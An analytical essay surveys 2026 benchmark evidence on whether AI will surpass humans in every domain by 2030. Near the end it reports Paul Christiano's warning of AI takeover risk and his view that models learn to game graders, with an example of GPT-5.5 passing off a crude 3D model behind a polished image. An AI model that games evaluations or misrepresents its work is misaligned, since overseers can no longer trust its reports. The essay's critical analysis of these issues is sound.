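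In their November proposal, Altman and Brockman don't use the word "singularity". They name a quantity that companies can measure but can't yet compare with each other, and say that development should stop at certain values until safety work catches up. If OpenAI publishes the first of those values, outsiders will see whether the company keeps to it.

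## December 2026: how far AI is from exceeding people in every domain

In December 2026, the forecast that AI will exceed human intelligence in all domains by 2030 had three or four years left. AI had just proved a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859, but the best agent still failed more than half of the ordinary freelance projects that researchers gave it. How close the forecast is to coming true depends partly on what it means.

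### What "all domains" could mean

"All domains" could mean every intellectual task, which is anything people do by thinking and communicating. It could mean every paid job, which adds work such as plumbing, nursing and hairdressing. It could also include everything people do with their bodies, such as playing football and bathing a baby. The word "intelligence" suggests only intellectual tasks, but these are hard to separate from physical ones, because much of a surgeon's skill with a scalpel is in the brain.

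Employment is a poor guide to whether AI has surpassed people. The public might still want human judges even if AI did every part of the job better. A company might also replace its call centre with a system that gives worse answers but costs much less.

The wording also doesn't specify which people AI has to surpass. An average adult can't draft a merger agreement, read an X-ray or translate Finnish, so AI passed average adults in many fields some time ago. A stricter reading would require AI to surpass the best expert in each field. Because "all" allows no exceptions, this standard is slightly stricter than superintelligence, a term the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) uses in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* for superiority at "virtually every cognitive task".

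"AI" is also ambiguous because it could mean one system that does everything or the best available system for each job. In 2026 one system drove taxis and another proved theorems, but neither could do both. In his sentence about 2030, Altman predicted models that do things people can't, without specifying any of these standards.

### Mathematics

AI has gone furthest beyond people in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning it was too easy to show differences between the best models.

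The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder test because nobody had an answer to compare with. It states that the important zeros of a particular function, which govern how prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on it. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude in about six weeks.

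The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

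AI has now proved a theorem that the best experts could not. But mathematicians also choose which approaches to try, and they explain their results to others. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach before Claude made advances involving some mathematics beyond his command. One success cannot show how long Claude would have taken to find that approach alone. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof, so someone still has to turn it into an argument that people can follow and use elsewhere.

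AI may soon take over some of that work as well. A team of 1,000 agents running Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 30 hours. An earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). But the agents were translating a known proof into more formal language, whereas explaining one to human readers requires a sense of what they will find illuminating.

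### Physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on problems closer to physicists' daily work. Specialists contributed 50 problems, the hardest they could devise in their own areas with answers that were unpublished, easy to check and difficult to guess. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted a calculation from one of their recent papers. One problem is to calculate a quantity related to black holes in four-dimensional spacetime, although the published paper had worked in five dimensions. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got it wrong.

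GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems without hints, at an average of $2.33 each. It still solved 46 without web access, so it must have memorised a good deal of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues first marked several more of its answers wrong, but after consulting the contributors they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) likewise found that the leading models scored close to the maximum on the main physics tests after experts re-graded the answers.

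These problems all begin after a physicist has done the part that is hardest for AI, which is picking a question worth asking and turning it into a definite calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at switching direction in this way. When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a person would probably find dull. Chandra and colleagues called this a lack of "taste", but acknowledged that they couldn't quantify it and that other researchers might have had different experiences.

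They also wrote in October that agents had not yet achieved a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Within weeks, according to Mediasat, Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems involving black holes and quantum gravity. Some open problems are obscure, so solving these two may not be a breakthrough, but it goes beyond adapting a known calculation.

### Freelance projects

Most people don't do work like theoretical physics. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested a broader range of work in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought or otherwise obtained 240 finished projects from professionals, mostly freelancers who sell their services online. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, product designs and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

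An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must produce the finished work. Three people compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The agent's score is the percentage of projects the majority accepts. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Some failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

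By July 2026 the best score had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, both released in September, scored about 21%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* shows that Fable 5.2 had the best score in November, at 41.3%.

Part of the rise in scores up to July came from the Center for AI Safety giving agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work. The gain still counts, because the forecast depends on what AI can do with good tools, but the models themselves improved more slowly than the scores did.

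If the odds of success keep multiplying at the same rate as between October 2025 and November 2026, AI will reach 95% on the index around the end of 2027, well before the 2030 deadline. This calculation is crude, because the equipment changed during that period and the remaining projects may be hard for different reasons than the ones AI can already do.

Agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones. They could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not do other work that is quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving video game. Extrapolating the time horizon to forecast when AI will surpass people in every domain is therefore risky, because it assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer.

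Even a score of 100% on the index wouldn't fulfill the forecast. It would mean that AI matched the professionals who supplied the projects, few of whom are probably the best in the world at what they do. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded physical work, teamwork and anything that requires talking to a client, such as tutoring. The index is good evidence of how fast AI is catching up with competent freelancers, but we can infer little from it about how AI compares with the best experts.

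### Long office tasks

AI does worse when it has to work out for itself what matters. On 2 November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a set of long assignments in eleven fields. In one, an agent has to work through some 2,000 files on a fictional fund's purchase of about 62% of a snack company. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The instructions in earlier tests of office work contained all the necessary details, which a junior employee would have to find.

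Other tests in 2026 gave similar results. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about a quarter of the tasks in an exam that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built from professionals' real assignments. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks, the best model in June met every requirement on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The stronger models mostly met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several documents.

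Scores like 3% may make AI look further from competence than it is, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only 12% of the time. At 98%, it will meet them all 67% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore turn a very low score into a respectable one within a year or two. But employers have good reason to score this way, since one disastrous clause can ruin an otherwise sound contract.

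Newer models had not solved the problem by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. This result counts against the forecast more than a low score on an obscure puzzle would, because Epoch's work is largely research and writing about AI, which should suit a language model well.

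### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

A good specialist recognises a question that is beyond their knowledge. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measures this by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October the company had found rates of 50% for Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

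Suppose two models each know the answers to half the questions. If one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%, about 37% of the first model's answers will be wrong, compared with fewer than 4% of the second's. A person who has to rely on the answers without checking them would be much better off with the second model, even though both know the same amount.

The wide range among companies suggests that guessing is an avoidable fault in language models, so it is a weak reason to doubt the 2030 forecast. But the range does show that a model can be the best in one respect and far from the best in another. Artificial Analysis didn't give human specialists the same questions, so its figures don't show whether people do better.

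### Driving

Driving is the physical job in which AI has the best record against people. Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found that its taxis were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Because the comparison is with typical drivers, some of whom are tired or drunk, it doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are safer than the best professional drivers.

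On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody crashed or got hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Almost any licensed driver would understand what a row of police cars across the road means. A machine can have far fewer accidents than people and still do worse in an unusual situation, which matters for a forecast that AI will exceed people in every domain.

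### Hands

Robots' hands are further behind. AI's best recent results come from simulations, in which a model controls a virtual robot. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of this kind. Its predecessor scored 27.6%. A simulated robot can practise millions of times without breaking anything, but the simulation only approximates how real objects slip, bend and stick.

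In another November result, Fable 5.2 designed a USB speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and all three worked without electrical changes. But the model had no connection to test instruments or manufacturing machines. People at the circuit-board maker Diode assembled the devices, and engineers did the physical testing, according to Libnanews' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Nobody ran full electrical, thermal or safety tests.

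Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, expects humanoid robots in everyday use to surpass the dexterity of human hands only after 2036, Vesti.bg reports. His 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued that companies were training robots mostly on video, which records what hands do but not what they feel. There is no record of touch comparable to the enormous stock of text available to language models, so companies will have to build sensors and collect the data.

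The jump in simulated robot control is some evidence against Brooks, because it suggests that general models can learn part of the skill without being built for it. But it isn't evidence against his point about touch. His date also includes time to manufacture and install the robots, so a laboratory might build one outstanding pair of hands several years earlier. To meet the 2030 deadline with physical work included, those hands would have to outperform surgeons, violin makers and hairdressers within about four years, and none of the 2026 results come close to that.

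### What forecasters expect

The September reports about Altman cited a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better than people by 2047. Researchers in a similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. The 2023 group also gave even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116.

Both questions asked about what machines could do better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted them. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the two dates should be close together, not 69 years apart. People probably imagine different things when they read the two questions. "Every task" may suggest a list of exercises, while "every occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a nursery teacher. If rewording the question moves the answer by seven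 decades, neither date is a reliable forecast. The researchers also answered before AI agents were useful for office work, so the survey is best read as a record of opinion in 2023.

Professional forecasters have done badly too. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. A single miss doesn't prove much, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But Williams, who counts himself among the sceptics, thinks the record on AI's abilities so far favours people who expected fast progress.

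Optimists, by contrast, have overestimated how quickly AI would overtake people at work. Yiyou Sun, a core author of the Berkeley exam, told an interviewer that the team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to beat people "in almost everything" by 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Agents failed three-quarters of the exam's tasks in 2026, so those predictions look too early. Optimists underestimated how much ordinary work differs from mathematics, which AI mastered faster than sceptics expected.

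Ege Erdil co-authored the 2023 work on hyperbolic growth. In a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, gave a darker forecast that month at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). If he is right, AI will be extremely powerful by the end of 2029, but it need not surpass people in every domain. A system that was superb at hacking, planning and persuasion could be dangerous even if it could not do manual work such as cutting hair.

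Christiano's reason for worrying also affects how to interpret AI's test scores. He thinks training rewards models for getting high marks, whether or not they actually help people, and that models are learning to game the marking. A small example comes from the freelance projects, where one client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, so someone who looked only at the picture would have overestimated the work.

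### Tasks with answers and tasks without

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan explain this uneven progress as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and its performance on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly its effects arrive.

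The 2026 results mostly fit this description. AI scored 97.6% on mathematics problems with checkable answers and 98% on physics calculations, but only 12% on GDPx and 3% on AA-Briefcase. Training partly explains the difference. Checkable answers let a model practise on a large scale, as Patel argued about mathematics, but a person has to judge an advertisement or a business plan, which is slow and expensive.

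AI judges would be much cheaper than human ones, but they aren't yet good enough. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with people on average about older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. To judge the bathroom project properly, it would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, which is the kind of work AI was bad at. A model trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to produce convincing pictures of work it hadn't done.

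The Remote Labor Index is also the best evidence against a permanent gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Only people could reliably judge its projects, yet the top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of this gain probably came from skills that models learned on checkable tasks, such as writing code, operating software and noticing their own mistakes. If such skills keep carrying over, AI will master open-ended tasks later than it did mathematics, but not necessarily much later.

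### The hardest domain sets the date

AI can't be more likely to surpass people in every domain than in the hardest one. If it had a 95% chance of surpassing people in each of twenty domains by 2030, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of surpassing them in all twenty. The chances aren't independent, because a better model improves in many domains at once, so the overall probability would be higher than 36%, but no higher than 95%.

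If physical work counts, the hardest domain is probably skilled manual work, and the evidence is strongly against AI exceeding people at it by 2030. Waymo's safety record doesn't change this, since driving needs very little dexterity.

If only intellectual tasks count and AI has to beat an average adult, 2030 looks much more plausible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people work out by playing them. Its designers chose the games because they were easy for people and hard for AI. The main doubts are whether AI will be able to learn a job over months as people can, which current models can't do, and whether it will notice when a situation has changed.

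Beating the best expert at every intellectual task is a harder standard, and the closest to what the September reports attributed to Altman. The results in mathematics and physics and the rapid rise in freelance work favour the forecast. The office tests and the agents' weakness at choosing what to work on count against it. Agents may improve quickly at office work, because small gains in reliability greatly increase the share of tasks they complete without error.

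Skill at choosing research problems is harder to assess. Physicists share a rough sense of what makes a problem interesting, but they disagree about many cases and may need decades to find out who was right. In 2030, an AI could be better than any of them at choosing problems, and they might not be able to tell.
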